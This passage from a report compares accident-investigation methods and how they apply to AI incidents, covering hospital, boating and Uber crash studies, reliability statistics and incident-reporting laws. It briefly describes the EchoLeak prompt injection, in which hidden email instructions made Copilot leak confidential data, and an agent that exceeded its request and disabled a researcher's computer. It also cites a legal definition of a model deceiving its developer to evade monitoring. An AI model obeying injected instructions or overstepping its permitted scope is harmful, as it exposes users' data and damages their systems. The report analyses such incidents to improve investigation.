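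Pittaras and McGregor designed Goals, Methods and Failures, their scheme for labelling incidents in the AI Incident Database, to work without inside information. Annotators first identify the system's goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. They then use earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer what technology the system probably used. They infer the likely technical failures from the goal, the technology and the earlier incidents. Annotators attach each label to the passage in the reports that supports it, so others can check their reasoning.

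The procedure makes good use of thin evidence, but an annotator who consults earlier labels, many of them only "potential", may repeat an old guess and make it look like a pattern. The labels are also coarse. Annotators attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", but Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records might show a more specific cause, such as instructions that led the people rating the chatbot's answers to give biased feedback. Sidhu and colleagues add that technology labels go out of date quickly. Annotators using a list of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

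Ezell and colleagues' own framework assumes that investigators can obtain more. It sorts the possible causes of an incident involving an AI agent into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
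- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent did. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels do not imply a human-like mind.

They apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the report, which makes it closer to a near miss than an accident.

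| Factor | What public information suggests | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the data from leaving. | Documents on the defences and on the later fix |
| Contextual | An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot read. | Logs of the email and of the prompts that followed |
| Cognitive | Copilot failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied. | Reasoning traces and outputs |

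The two possibilities in the last row resemble the two explanations for the deleted database. Outsiders cannot tell which possibility is correct, so they cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix removed the cause or only blocked this particular email.

The framework also fits a case in which an agent running computer commands did real damage. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent built on Claude to connect to his desktop computer over his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to alter the computer's system until the machine no longer worked. Two contextual factors were that Shlegeris had not specified where to stop and that the agent had enough access to change the system. A system factor was that the scaffolding evidently let the agent continue with nobody watching. Going beyond the request was an error of decision-making, or perhaps of understanding.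 A list of the commands would establish their order, but only a reasoning trace or a replay could help to show which kind of error it was.

Sorting the causes this way is useful because different people can fix different groups of them. Shlegeris could restrict the access, while only Anthropic could retrain the model. But the framework has no obvious place for managers or regulators. If the bank's credit model were an agent, investigators could record the data supplier's new code as a contextual factor, but they might never ask why the bank paid its loan officers by the file. Ezell and colleagues say the categories produce hypotheses and are not exhaustive, but they do not test whether two investigators would sort the same incident the same way.

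### Who holds the records

The methods need different amounts of evidence, and most of that evidence belongs to someone other than the person harmed.

| Method | Records it needs | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | Dated logs of prompts, outputs, tool use and approvals | The organisation using the AI, and its developer |
| CAST | The same logs, records of decisions and oversight, and interviews | Managers, suppliers and regulators |
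| Replay | Complete inputs, the exact model version and settings, and the state of the tools | Mostly the developer, though users hold local files and permissions |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Public reports | Anyone |
| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Logs, reasoning traces, records of model changes and details of the tools | The developer and the organisation using the AI |

Many of these records don't last. When Ezell and colleagues checked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. These agreements protect privacy but can make a later replay impossible. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.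 They also want developers to log the changes in every model version. If investigators could see that log, it would solve the problem of silent updates.

For sensitive material, they suggest that investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special connection that gives more access to the model than customers have. They cite as a precedent the pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1 model by British and American government institutes. But a developer has good reasons to cooperate with testers before a launch, and may be less forthcoming with investigators whose findings could support a lawsuit.

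CAST depends on records of who made decisions and why, which software companies often keep badly. Kroll and colleagues note that programmers' tools save every version of the code automatically, while the reasons for changing a requirement survive, at best, in scattered notes. Regulated fields such as medical devices and flight control are the exception. At the bank, an investigator could probably find the day the new supplier code reached the model, but not who decided that nobody needed to test it. More paperwork would only partly solve the problem, since Kroll and colleagues also warn that a mass of irrelevant documents can be worse than none.

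Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. Du and Chen note that companies keep them for debugging, so they often don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. These gaps matter little when a company is repairing its own product, but they matter a great deal when a customer and a developer blame each other. Du and Chen propose that every agent sign its messages and store them in a record that nobody can alter without being detected. Even that record would miss influences from outside it, such as an engineer's spoken instruction to a colleague.

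### What the law makes companies report

Laws can oblige companies to share some of this information. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires companies to report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. It doesn't require them to report near misses. For example, if a triage program puts a stroke patient at the back of the queue and a nurse steps in before the patient is harmed, the company doesn't have to report it, even though the program may make the same mistake again.

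California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and covers a shorter list of four events. The first two are death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report these events to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York defines reportable events the same way. The database deletion would not qualify, because it injured nobody, involved no deception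 and was far from catastrophic.

A timely report may contain little about causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that has fields for what went wrong with the system, the likely cause, and identifying details such as the product's serial number and software version. It leaves definite root causes to a final report. The OECD's proposed form goes further and covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance and human error. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came closest to addressing the difficulty with learned models. Under that draft, developers were to describe the outputs that led to a serious incident and, as far as possible, the factors that contributed to producing them.

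A replay needs the prompts, the settings and the state of the tools, as well as a serial number or software version. An authority would have to request these separately, and quickly, before the logs are deleted. If a company kept logs for 30 days, noticed the harm at once and reported it on the fifteenth day, the authority would have half that period left to request them. At the bank, complaints accumulated with a team that couldn't reach the people running the model, so the first month's records could be gone before anyone knew there was an incident to report.

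## Which method lists more causes

Advocates of CAST say that it finds more causes than other methods, and Wong and Pawlicki report healthcare comparisons that support this claim. Several groups of researchers have applied two or more methods to the same accident, and one group compared a hospital trust's reports from before and after it stopped using RCA. None of the incidents involved an AI system. The comparisons are small, and few isolate the effect of the method, because the people using the newer method often had an expert to guide them, more time, or a finished report to start from.

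### One factor or three

The length of a list depends partly on how its authors divide up what they found. Suppose two teams investigate the invented sepsis case and produce these lists:

| | RCA team | CAST team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The feed of laboratory results stalled. | The program had a false picture of the patient, because the feed stalled and it treated missing values as normal. |
| 2 | The program treated missing values as normal. | No doctor could receive a warning, because paging was off and the on-call post was empty. |
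| 3 | Managers had ended the manual rounds. | Managers had ended the manual rounds. |
| 4 | The hospital had turned paging off. | The managers did not know that paging was off. |
| 5 | The on-call post was empty. | |

The RCA team listed five causes and the CAST team listed four, although the CAST team found everything the RCA team found and also learned something about the managers. The CAST team put two factors into each of its first two entries. If it had listed them separately, as the RCA team did, it would have had six entries. Regrouping the factors can therefore change which list is longer without any new finding about the accident.

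CAST can also list more causes because its investigators record each controller's actions, beliefs and feedback separately. They might write that the nurse passed the woman over, that she believed the woman was stable, and that the screen showed the woman in green. An RCA team could put all of that in one line, "the screen misled the nurse".

In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) sorted 923 contributory factors from Australian investigations by level, such as the people involved, their tools or the organisation. Many factors belonged to more than one level, so the 923 factors produced 1,458 classifications, or 58% more. Both numbers fairly describe the same reports, but counting factors for one method and classifications for another would create a large difference that had nothing to do with the methods.

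### What hospitals usually list

The same Australian reports provide a baseline for judging a new method. Bowditch and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023, 100 from each of three states, all into incidents with the highest harm rating. The median report listed two contributory factors. The longest list had 14, and 70 reports (23%) had none. If anything, these counts are too high, because they include "lessons learnt", which investigators noted but did not think had contributed directly to the harm.

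Factors to do with the people involved, such as how a care team communicated, made up 47% of the classifications, while organisational factors made up only 19%. In 32 of the reports, investigators named only factors to do with people. Almost all the investigators nevertheless wrote that they had used a systems approach, so the method named in a report does not reliably show what the investigators did.

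Most teams that reopen a case with time to spare will probably find a third factor whatever method they use, so a method doesn't have to be very good to beat a median of two factors. A comparison between CAST and a hospital's original analysis may therefore reflect how rushed the hospital was.

The figures also cover methods other than RCA. Investigators used RCA or its successor RCA² in 39% of the 300 cases and AcciMap in only four, and Bowditch and colleagues leave the comparison of methods to future research. They mention aviation research in which human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and organisations, found 15 or 16 factors per incident. They suggest that hospital investigators concentrate too much on whoever was closest to the harm. That is plausible, but the specialists' training or better aviation records could also explain much of the gap.

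### An insulin overdose analysed twice

A British hospital admitted a patient who had fallen at home. A specialist diabetes nurse recommended 10 units of insulin a day, but a doctor misread the handwritten note and prescribed 100. Nurses gave the overdose twice. After the patient moved to another provider, staff there gave it a third time before an advanced nurse practitioner noticed the error.

Ten hospital staff investigated with RCA. They interviewed the people involved and read the medical records and procedures. They then drew a timeline and a fishbone diagram, which sorts factors under headings such as training and equipment. They named the doctor's misreading as the root cause and called it human error, although they also used a decision tree for judging blame and cleared the staff involved.

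Canham, Jun and colleagues then reanalysed the overdose with STAMP in *Integrating Systemic Accident Analysis into Patient Safety Incident Investigation Practices*. Two human factors researchers drew a control structure from the RCA report and took it to two workshops. The first had 18 participants from the local health service, including patient representatives, none of whom had worked on the RCA. The second had four participants, three of them from the original RCA team.

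Canham and colleagues print the two sets of findings side by side without adding them up. Counting every labelled entry gives 18 for RCA and 15 for STAMP. But three of the RCA entries do not describe a problem (one is that the two ward nurses belonged to an established team), and two others repeat points made elsewhere in the list. Removing those five leaves RCA with 13. Three of the STAMP entries make the same point about different people, that they took the prescription to be correct, and merging these leaves STAMP with 13 as well.

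The lists differ more in content than in length. The RCA team noted that the doctor was working away from his or her usual ward and that the insulin came in several strengths. Neither fact appears among the STAMP control flaws. The STAMP analysts noted that the specialist nurse got no feedback about what the doctor had prescribed. They also asked how the hospital designs and approves its forms, and why it split the doctor's information between paper and computer.

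The gap in recommendations is much wider. RCA produced 4 and STAMP produced 12. Two of RCA's recommendations, a new assessment form and an insulin safety strategy, were already under way before the incident. The other two were personal reflection and online training. STAMP's list also includes the new form, which leaves 2 new ideas from RCA and 11 from STAMP. One of the 11 was to train the specialist nurses to prescribe insulin, so that doctors would not have to read their handwriting. Others are closer to reminders, such as regularly telling ward nurses to query doses that worry them. Canham and colleagues accept that many of the STAMP recommendations would need more work before a hospital could carry them out.

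STAMP probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The STAMP analysts started with everything the RCA team had learned, and the researchers then spent another 26 hours on the case. The health service participants together spent 62 more hours in the workshops, if everyone stayed to the end. Nobody recorded how long the RCA took, but it was the concise version that British hospitals used for incidents causing no more than moderate harm. RCA team members usually did such work alongside treating patients.

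Canham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the difference came from STAMP and how much from the experts who ran the workshops. The original investigators' reactions suggest that the second analysis contributed more than extra hours of work. One had previously felt that "my team were really to blame" and now saw several causes. All four participants in the second workshop said they would make additional recommendations. But they also said they would need expert help to use STAMP again, and an expert leading a second RCA might have changed their minds just as much.

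### Thirty heart operations

In *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events* (2016), Samost, Dekker and colleagues used CAST to analyze 30 adverse events in cardiovascular surgery at a large medical center. They traced unsafe behavior to the design of the system rather than to negligence or incompetence, and argued that CAST is a more powerful alternative to the models behind RCA. Leveson, who developed CAST, was a co-author.

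They compared against the lessons that typical RCA techniques would yield. Giving the same 30 operations to a capable RCA team would have been a stronger test, because people who favor one method may underestimate what a good team could do with the other.

The CAST analysis also had the advantage of combining events. Canham and colleagues describe how it mapped the flaws from all 30 onto a single control structure. An instrument missing from ten operations looks like a weakness in how the hospital prepares for surgery, though any one of those cases might look like bad luck. An RCA team could also have seen such patterns by pooling the 30 events, so part of any gain may come from analysing incidents in batches rather than from CAST itself.

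### Before and after England dropped RCA

England's National Health Service has since replaced RCA with what it calls systems-based investigation, and it endorses SEIPS, the work-system framework. Hospitals previously had to investigate every serious incident, but they can now choose which ones to investigate fully.

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared reports from a large mental health trust that made the change in 2023. They took all seven full investigations the trust completed in the year from January 2024, all of which used SEIPS, and a random seven of the 28 RCA reports completed in the year from January 2022. They counted recommendations, not causes, and when one recommendation contained several solutions, they counted each separately.

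| | RCA | SEIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Average per report | 8.1 | 19.4 |
| Administrative, such as training or a revised policy | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Changes to the design of the work | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

(The paper gives the SEIPS total as 135 in one place and 136 in another.)

The newer reports contained more than twice as many recommendations, but 74 of the 79 extra ones were administrative, the least effective kind on the researchers' scale. In both sets, the most common recommendation was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. The newer reports had more recommendations about the organisation, but many of these were to update a policy, and an updated policy still depends on busy people remembering it.

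Challinor and colleagues think systems-based investigations may be better at finding solutions, but they give two other explanations. The trust carried out a quarter as many full investigations under the new rules, so each may have had more staff and time. The kinds of incident also differed. All seven newer cases were non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the older ones included a medication error and a decline in a patient's physical health. A homicide would probably lead to more recommendations than a medication error under any method.

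They also graded the reports with a tool based on the standards for the new investigations. The newer reports averaged 1.73 out of 2 and the older ones 1.09. This shows that the trust followed its new instructions, but an RCA written in 2022 was likely to score poorly on the tool. Reports also score higher if they avoid counterfactual reasoning. This is a sensible way to discourage remarks about what a nurse should have done, but an investigator who never asks what would have happened otherwise cannot test whether a factor was a cause.

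### A boat that capsized

A comparison based on an accident at a Norwegian fish farm comes closer to isolating the effect of the method, because the same people applied both methods to the same documents. In autumn 2013, two workers began a shift at three in the morning by loading a boat with sacks of fish feed. Less than a kilometre from the quay, the boat began to lean. They turned back and sped up, but the boat capsized, and they swam about 250 metres to shore in the cold.

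Holen, Utne and Holmen (2014), in *A preliminary accident investigation on a Norwegian fish farm*, analysed the accident with STEP and with CAST. They worked from documents supplied by the company, including interview notes and a technical analysis. The findings overlap in part:

| Finding | With STEP | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| The workers had not learned how loading affects the boat's stability. | Yes | Yes |
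| No instrument on board warned of a loss of stability. | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up may have let water in faster. | Yes | Yes |
| The life raft did not release. | Yes | No |
| Bulkheads might have stopped water spreading inside the hull. | Yes | No |
| One of the workers was on a first shift at the farm. | No | Yes |
| Workers at another farm had handed the boat over the day before, with only informal advice. | No | Yes |
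| The company had received few documents about the boat when it took over the previous owner. | No | Yes |

Holen and colleagues' CAST analysis went back to a company takeover several years before the accident. For STEP, they had to choose a first event fairly close to the accident. They chose the start of the shift, so the diagram left out the handover on the previous day. They note that background conditions can still come up during a STEP investigation, but that the method gives no guidance on how to look for them.

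The life raft is a more awkward case for CAST because Holen and colleagues defined the hazard as the boat's loss of buoyancy, which a raft does nothing to prevent. An analyst looking for inadequate controls on buoyancy has little reason to inspect it. If they had also treated workers in cold water as a hazard, the raft would have belonged in the analysis. They completed only a small part of CAST, identifying five control relationships and examining one in detail, so a full analysis might have included the raft anyway.

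Holen and colleagues describe six problem areas from STEP and give no total for CAST. The six areas are hard to use as a count of causes because one area can include several. The loading of the sacks, for example, covers the number of sacks, the height of the stacks, the lack of training and the absence of loading instructions. For CAST, the one relationship they examined in detail yields three unsafe decisions, two of them marked with question marks, and three flaws in what the workers knew. These also add up to six, but the match with the STEP total is almost meaningless.

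Using the same analysts for both methods removes differences in skill, but what they notice during one analysis could help them with the other. Plotting the sinking minute by minute makes the control structure easier to work out afterwards, and an analyst who already knows about the takeover will read the timeline differently.

### Working from somebody else's report

In their comparison of methods on the Grayrigg derailment, Underwood and Waterson used the same evidence for each method, the official report by Britain's rail accident investigators. Underwood applied STAMP and the Swiss cheese method used by Australia's ATSB, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. Each marked the passages of the report that fitted the categories of the method he was using. They then reviewed each other's results and discussed any disagreements until they resolved them.

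They took this last step from Salmon and colleagues, who in 2012 compared AcciMap and STAMP with HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), a checklist based on the Swiss cheese model. Discussion helps remove careless errors, but the final charts are no longer independent, since each analyst has seen the other's findings before finishing his own.

Every method was applied to the same evidence, so none could list more causes because its users had done more interviews. The comparison tested only how much of a known set of facts each method has room for, and even that depended partly on the material. The ATSB's method officially has five levels, but the rail investigators had also looked at the regulator, so Underwood added a sixth level for those facts. The only occurrence event in his ATSB chart was the derailment, but he added the gradual loosening and breaking of the parts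 that held the rails in position. The chart has one event or about a dozen, depending on whether those additions count.

A comparison from Saudi Arabia shows how a template can supply the entries in a list of causes. A trainee died after entering a live high-voltage cabinet while the team leader was fetching equipment from the car. Alasmari, Balkhyour and Chakroun (2025), in *Analysis of electrocution accidents in complex systems based on four models*, analysed the death with a fault tree, HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP. They had copied out a standard list of control flaws beforehand, and the nine findings in their STAMP table follow its headings closely. Their AcciMap table has 14 entries over six levels, but six of the entries describe nothing wrong, such as the fact that the company operates in a regulated industry. AcciMap therefore lists five more causes than STAMP if every entry counts, but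 one fewer if those six are excluded.

Alasmari and colleagues preferred AcciMap and HFACS because both consider failures at different levels of the organisation. That is a poor reason to rank them above STAMP, which also covers those levels. A fairer objection, which they cite, is that STAMP takes time and requires knowledge of systems theory. They also criticise fault trees for neglecting organisational factors, yet their own fault tree analysis names a weak safety culture among its four root causes. Their paper is weak evidence about which method is best, but it does show that analysts who know what fault trees tend to leave out can include it.

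### The inventor's claim at Moerdijk

In the Joint Research Centre's exercise on the Shell Moerdijk explosions, four analysts each took a different method. Heinimaa took STEP, Verschueren took AcciMap, Leveson took CAST, and Bert Wolting took Storybuilder, a database with diagrams of the paths that lead to accidents. The exercise did not directly compare how many causes each method lists, because the team's notes contain no counts of causes and Heinimaa did not carry out a detailed STEP analysis of this accident. Her comments on STEP drew mainly on an earlier Finnish study.

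One striking difference in the notes concerns gaps in the available information. Wolting reported finding no serious gaps with Storybuilder, while Leveson wrote that the CAST analysis had raised several dozen questions that the accident report didn't answer, many of them about Shell's safety culture and management. These questions aren't causes, and some may have had unremarkable answers, but in a live investigation good questions help people decide whom to interview next. If raising such questions is CAST's main strength, comparisons based on finished reports will underrate it, because the analysts can't go back and ask them.

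Leveson claimed that CAST gives much more useful information than other methods. As evidence, she pointed to a public collection of papers and added that many other analyses were proprietary. She wrote that in many cases analysts had compared their results with the official report and found the report more limited. But an analyst who starts with an official report already has its causes, and usually has months or years of hindsight, so we would expect the second account to be fuller. A fair comparison would be with what another analyst could add to the same report in the same time using a different method.

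Verschueren, one of the two teammates who asked for proof, wanted to see it on another accident, the one at BP's Texas City refinery. The other, Wolting, later wrote that CAST can provide a broader and more systemic analysis if somebody needs one. Wolting used a different method, and this supports part of Leveson's claim, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. Leveson's own interest in CAST is a good reason for others to run the test.

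She also acknowledged that, after a CAST analysis of the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco, some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the number of recommendations. An organisation that can make only five changes this year will find it harder to choose from a list of fifty unless the investigators also say which ones matter most.

### Counting the causes of an AI incident

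Walsh and Schulker's CAST analysis of the health-risk score has no other analysis to compare it with. If someone did compare methods on an AI case, the number of causes each team listed could easily depend more on who was on the team than on the method. A machine learning engineer will probably notice that a model predicts the wrong thing or that its training data are out of date, while an experienced nurse will notice that nobody on the ward has time to read its warnings. If only the CAST team had an engineer, its longer list of faults in the model would be weak evidence that CAST finds more causes.

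Learned models also make it harder to decide what counts as one factor. One team could reasonably list the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people as a single cause, while another could list the three changes combined in that update. The second list is longer, but it implies that each change contributed, which no one has established.

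## Whether the listed causes are right and help prevention

Counting causes doesn't show whether they are correct, or whether anybody can use them to prevent the next incident.

Researchers test whether the listed causes are right by measuring reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently different investigators, or one investigator on two occasions, reach the same result with a method. Validity is how closely the causes a method yields match a trusted external standard, such as an analysis by experts. Agreement between investigators is weak evidence that the causes are right, because they may all make the same mistake, for example if their hospital taught them to write "human error". But poor agreement suggests a problem, because two very different lists of causes cannot both match the same standard.

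### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some of these studies use measures from signal detection theory, a framework for scoring yes-or-no judgments. Suppose a hospital gives an investigator 20 possible factors in the invented sepsis case. Experts have already decided that eight of them contributed to the harm, and the investigator picks nine.

| | Experts say it contributed | Experts say it did not |
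|---|---|---|
| Investigator picks it | 6 hits | 3 false alarms |
| Investigator rejects it | 2 misses | 9 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of the experts' causes that the investigator found, 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of the other factors that the investigator wrongly picked, 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25. Both rates are needed, since an investigator who picks all 20 factors gets a perfect hit rate.

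The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four numbers. With *H* for hits, *M* for misses, *FA* for false alarms and *CR* for correct rejections, it is

MCC = (*H* × *CR* − *FA* × *M*) / √((*H* + *FA*)(*H* + *M*)(*CR* + *FA*)(*CR* + *M*)).

Here the score is (54 − 6) / √(9 × 8 × 12 × 11) ≈ 0.49. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is about what guessing would score, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

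Adding obviously irrelevant factors to the list can raise the MCC even if the investigator's judgment is no better, which is a problem for these studies. Suppose the hospital adds 80 absurd factors, such as the color of the ward's curtains, and both the experts and the investigator reject them all. The hit rate stays at 0.75, but the false alarm rate drops to 0.03 and the MCC rises to 0.68. A low false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of skill when people had hundreds of options to reject.

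Researchers measure reliability by comparing one investigator's answers with another's instead of with the experts', so a hit means only that the two investigators gave the same answer.

### Thirty practitioners and the Uber crash

In March 2018 an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* used the crash to test AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches contributory factors to a network of the tasks in a system.

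Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors completed the study. After training and a practice case, each participant spent an hour analysing the crash with each method, working alone under exam conditions. They all repeated the analyses four weeks later. Most were new to the methods. Before the training, only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high, and only eight did so for AcciMap.

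| Method | What participants received | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 37 factors and a chart with eight levels | Put each factor on a level, then drew links between factors |
| CAST | 17 factors and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms | Matched each factor to a mechanism, then classified the failure |
| AcciNet | 35 factors and a finished network of 19 tasks | Matched each factor to a task, then classified it |

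The researchers measured agreement between analysts by taking ten of the more experienced participants and comparing each one's second attempt with everybody else's. They also compared each of the 30 participants' first and second attempts to measure how consistent each person was.

| Measure | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate between analysts (median) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
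| Hit rate for placing the factors (median) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate for linking or classifying them (median) | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| False alarm rate between analysts (median) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MCC between analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| MCC between one analyst's two attempts (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The researchers regarded a hit rate above 0.8 as acceptable, and every method fell well short. Analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used the other methods, so the researchers suggest that practitioners consider it, especially those who work alone or in small teams. The methods did not differ in how consistent each analyst was when repeating an analysis.

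Nearly all of CAST's lead over AcciMap in reliability comes from the second step. People placed factors about equally consistently with both methods. CAST users then chose a label for each failure, while AcciMap users had to decide which factors had influenced which, and 37 factors can form 666 pairs. Only four of the 30 participants came reasonably close to reproducing the AcciMap links they had drawn a month earlier. CAST may therefore look more reliable partly because its users had an easier task. An easier task can still be an advantage in practice. An organisation that uses an AcciMap's links to choose repairs is relying on the least consistent part of the map.

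The statistical evidence for CAST is also weaker than it seems. The 90 comparisons for each method came from ten people, who form 45 pairs, each compared in both directions.

A more serious limit is that the researchers gave participants the contributory factors. They did this to isolate the effect of the methods, but as a result the study tested how people sort causes, not whether they find them. CAST users also didn't have to draw the control structure, which is much of what makes the method difficult. The researchers expect that reliability would have been lower if participants had built their own. The study didn't include RCA, a fault tree or any other chain-of-events method, so the results can't help anyone choose between the two schools.

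The Uber car drove itself, which makes this study more relevant to AI than the comparisons on insulin, surgery or boats. But participants never had to work out why the car's software behaved as it did, because the material they received included anything they needed to know about it.

*Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) compared eight methods on the same crash and recommended AcciMap, together with an ActorMap, for investigating road collisions. Three of its researchers later worked on the reliability test that favored CAST. The two results are compatible because the earlier study judged the methods on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria, and a method can suit investigators very well even if different analysts get different results with it.

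### Agreement with experts

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, tested the validity of AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet by comparing practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. All three methods achieved similar, moderate results, and the team concluded that none was satisfactory. CAST users agreed with one another more than AcciMap users did, but their analyses were not clearly closer to the expert analysis.

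An expert analysis is a reasonable standard for teaching people a method but a weaker one for deciding what caused an accident, because experts also have to judge where a factor belongs and how to classify it. If two experts would disagree as often as the practitioners did, participants may have lost marks for good answers. Participants followed the same procedure as in the later study, so a high score would have shown that they sorted factors as an expert would, but not that those factors contributed to the pedestrian's death. Showing that would take evidence from outside the method, such as a replay of the software or a test accident in which researchers had planted the causes.

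### Analysts who started from scratch

When analysts choose their own factors, reliability depends on them finding the same causes as well as sorting them the same way. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four separate analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors, compared with 38% for the AcciMap analyses.

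This agrees with the Uber result and comes from a more realistic task. But each percentage describes a single pair of studies, and the two STAMP analyses may have been alike for reasons unrelated to STAMP, such as relying on the same documents. The percentages also aren't very stable. An earlier version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), reported 61% and 31% for the same comparison. The change may have occurred because deciding whether two differently worded factors are the same requires judgment.

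Filho and colleagues also found that the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. They call this figure validity, although validity usually means agreement with a trusted standard, and neither method is one. If the figure is typical, an organisation's choice of method determines most of its list of causes before anyone starts investigating. Some of the gap may come from wording, though. One analyst might write "poor inspection" in an AcciMap, while another might record the same problem in a STAMP analysis as inspectors receiving no information about the cargo.

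In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2022), three teams each drew an AcciMap of the same healthcare case. Their maps had 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The teams identified factors in the physical work and the people doing it more consistently than factors in the organisation. This is a problem for AcciMap, because finding organisational causes is the main reason to use it. Analysts may be guessing at these causes, since there is often little evidence for them.

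There is less evidence on the reliability of chain-of-events methods. *Validity and consistency assessment of accident analysis methods in the petroleum industry* (Ahmadi, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2019) tested methods used by oil and gas investigators. The Uber study does not include the 2019 paper among the three earlier tests of systems-based methods, so the paper doesn't directly compare those methods with CAST or AcciMap.

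Hospital reports give some idea of how RCA goes wrong in practice. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 RCA reports covering two years of serious events in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals. The most common root cause, with 152 of the 504 entries, was that staff had not followed a policy or guideline. Many reports called this a violation, which in human factors means a deliberate departure from the rules. Yet they explained that the person had forgotten a step or had been unaware of the situation, and gave no evidence of intent. In those cases the report's own evidence contradicted the listed cause, which may also have been unfair to the staff.

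### When investigators disagree

A defender of these methods can reply that analysts who list different causes may each have found real ones. *It's time to step it up* (Wiig, Braithwaite and Clay-Williams, 2020) encourages hospital investigators to look at an accident through several theories. Using one theory, they ask whether the hospital's safeguards were independent of each other. Using others, they ask what warnings staff had raised and how leaders had received them, or what financial pressure the managers were under. On the sepsis ward, three investigators who each used a different one of these sets of questions would produce three different lists of causes, and every entry could be correct. A hospital that wanted a full account would combine the lists.

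The trouble is that combining lists collects mistakes as well as causes, as the researchers on the Uber study point out. Take the investigator from the earlier example, who found six of the eight real causes and wrongly picked three of the other 12 factors. Add a second investigator who is equally good and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. On average, the results would be:

| What the hospital keeps | Real causes | Wrong entries | Share that is real |
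|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator's list | 6 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 67% |
| Everything that either one lists | 7.5 of 8 | 5.25 of 12 | 59% |
| Only what both list | 4.5 of 8 | 0.75 of 12 | 86% |

Early in an investigation, the longest list of possible causes is best, because a wrong entry might waste an hour on an interview, while a missed cause may be impossible to find once somebody deletes the logs. Before the hospital spends a year's budget on repairs, it should have better evidence than one person's opinion. Agreement between two investigators is a poor substitute for checking, since people who trained together often make the same mistakes. Investigators can settle some disagreements by looking at the on-call roster or by rerunning the program with the missing laboratory results restored.

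The reply is also less convincing when the same person gives different answers on two occasions. Participants in the Uber study had the same training, facts and list of factors both times, yet their two attempts correlated at only about 0.5. Some may have understood the crash better the second time, but professional background can't explain the change, because each person was compared with themselves.

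### Strong and weak recommendations

Finding the correct cause helps prevent another failure only if somebody acts on it. Researchers who study hospital investigations often grade the recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which mainly gives higher grades to actions that rely less on people changing their behavior. On the sepsis ward, a strong recommendation would be to change the program so it cannot show a green marker when data are missing. A checklist for the nurses would be medium, because it improves the system but works only if they use it, and telling them to be more careful would be weak.

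Bowditch and colleagues graded the recommendations in their 300 Australian investigations, and Kwok and colleagues used a similar version of the scale in Hong Kong.

| | Australia | Hong Kong |
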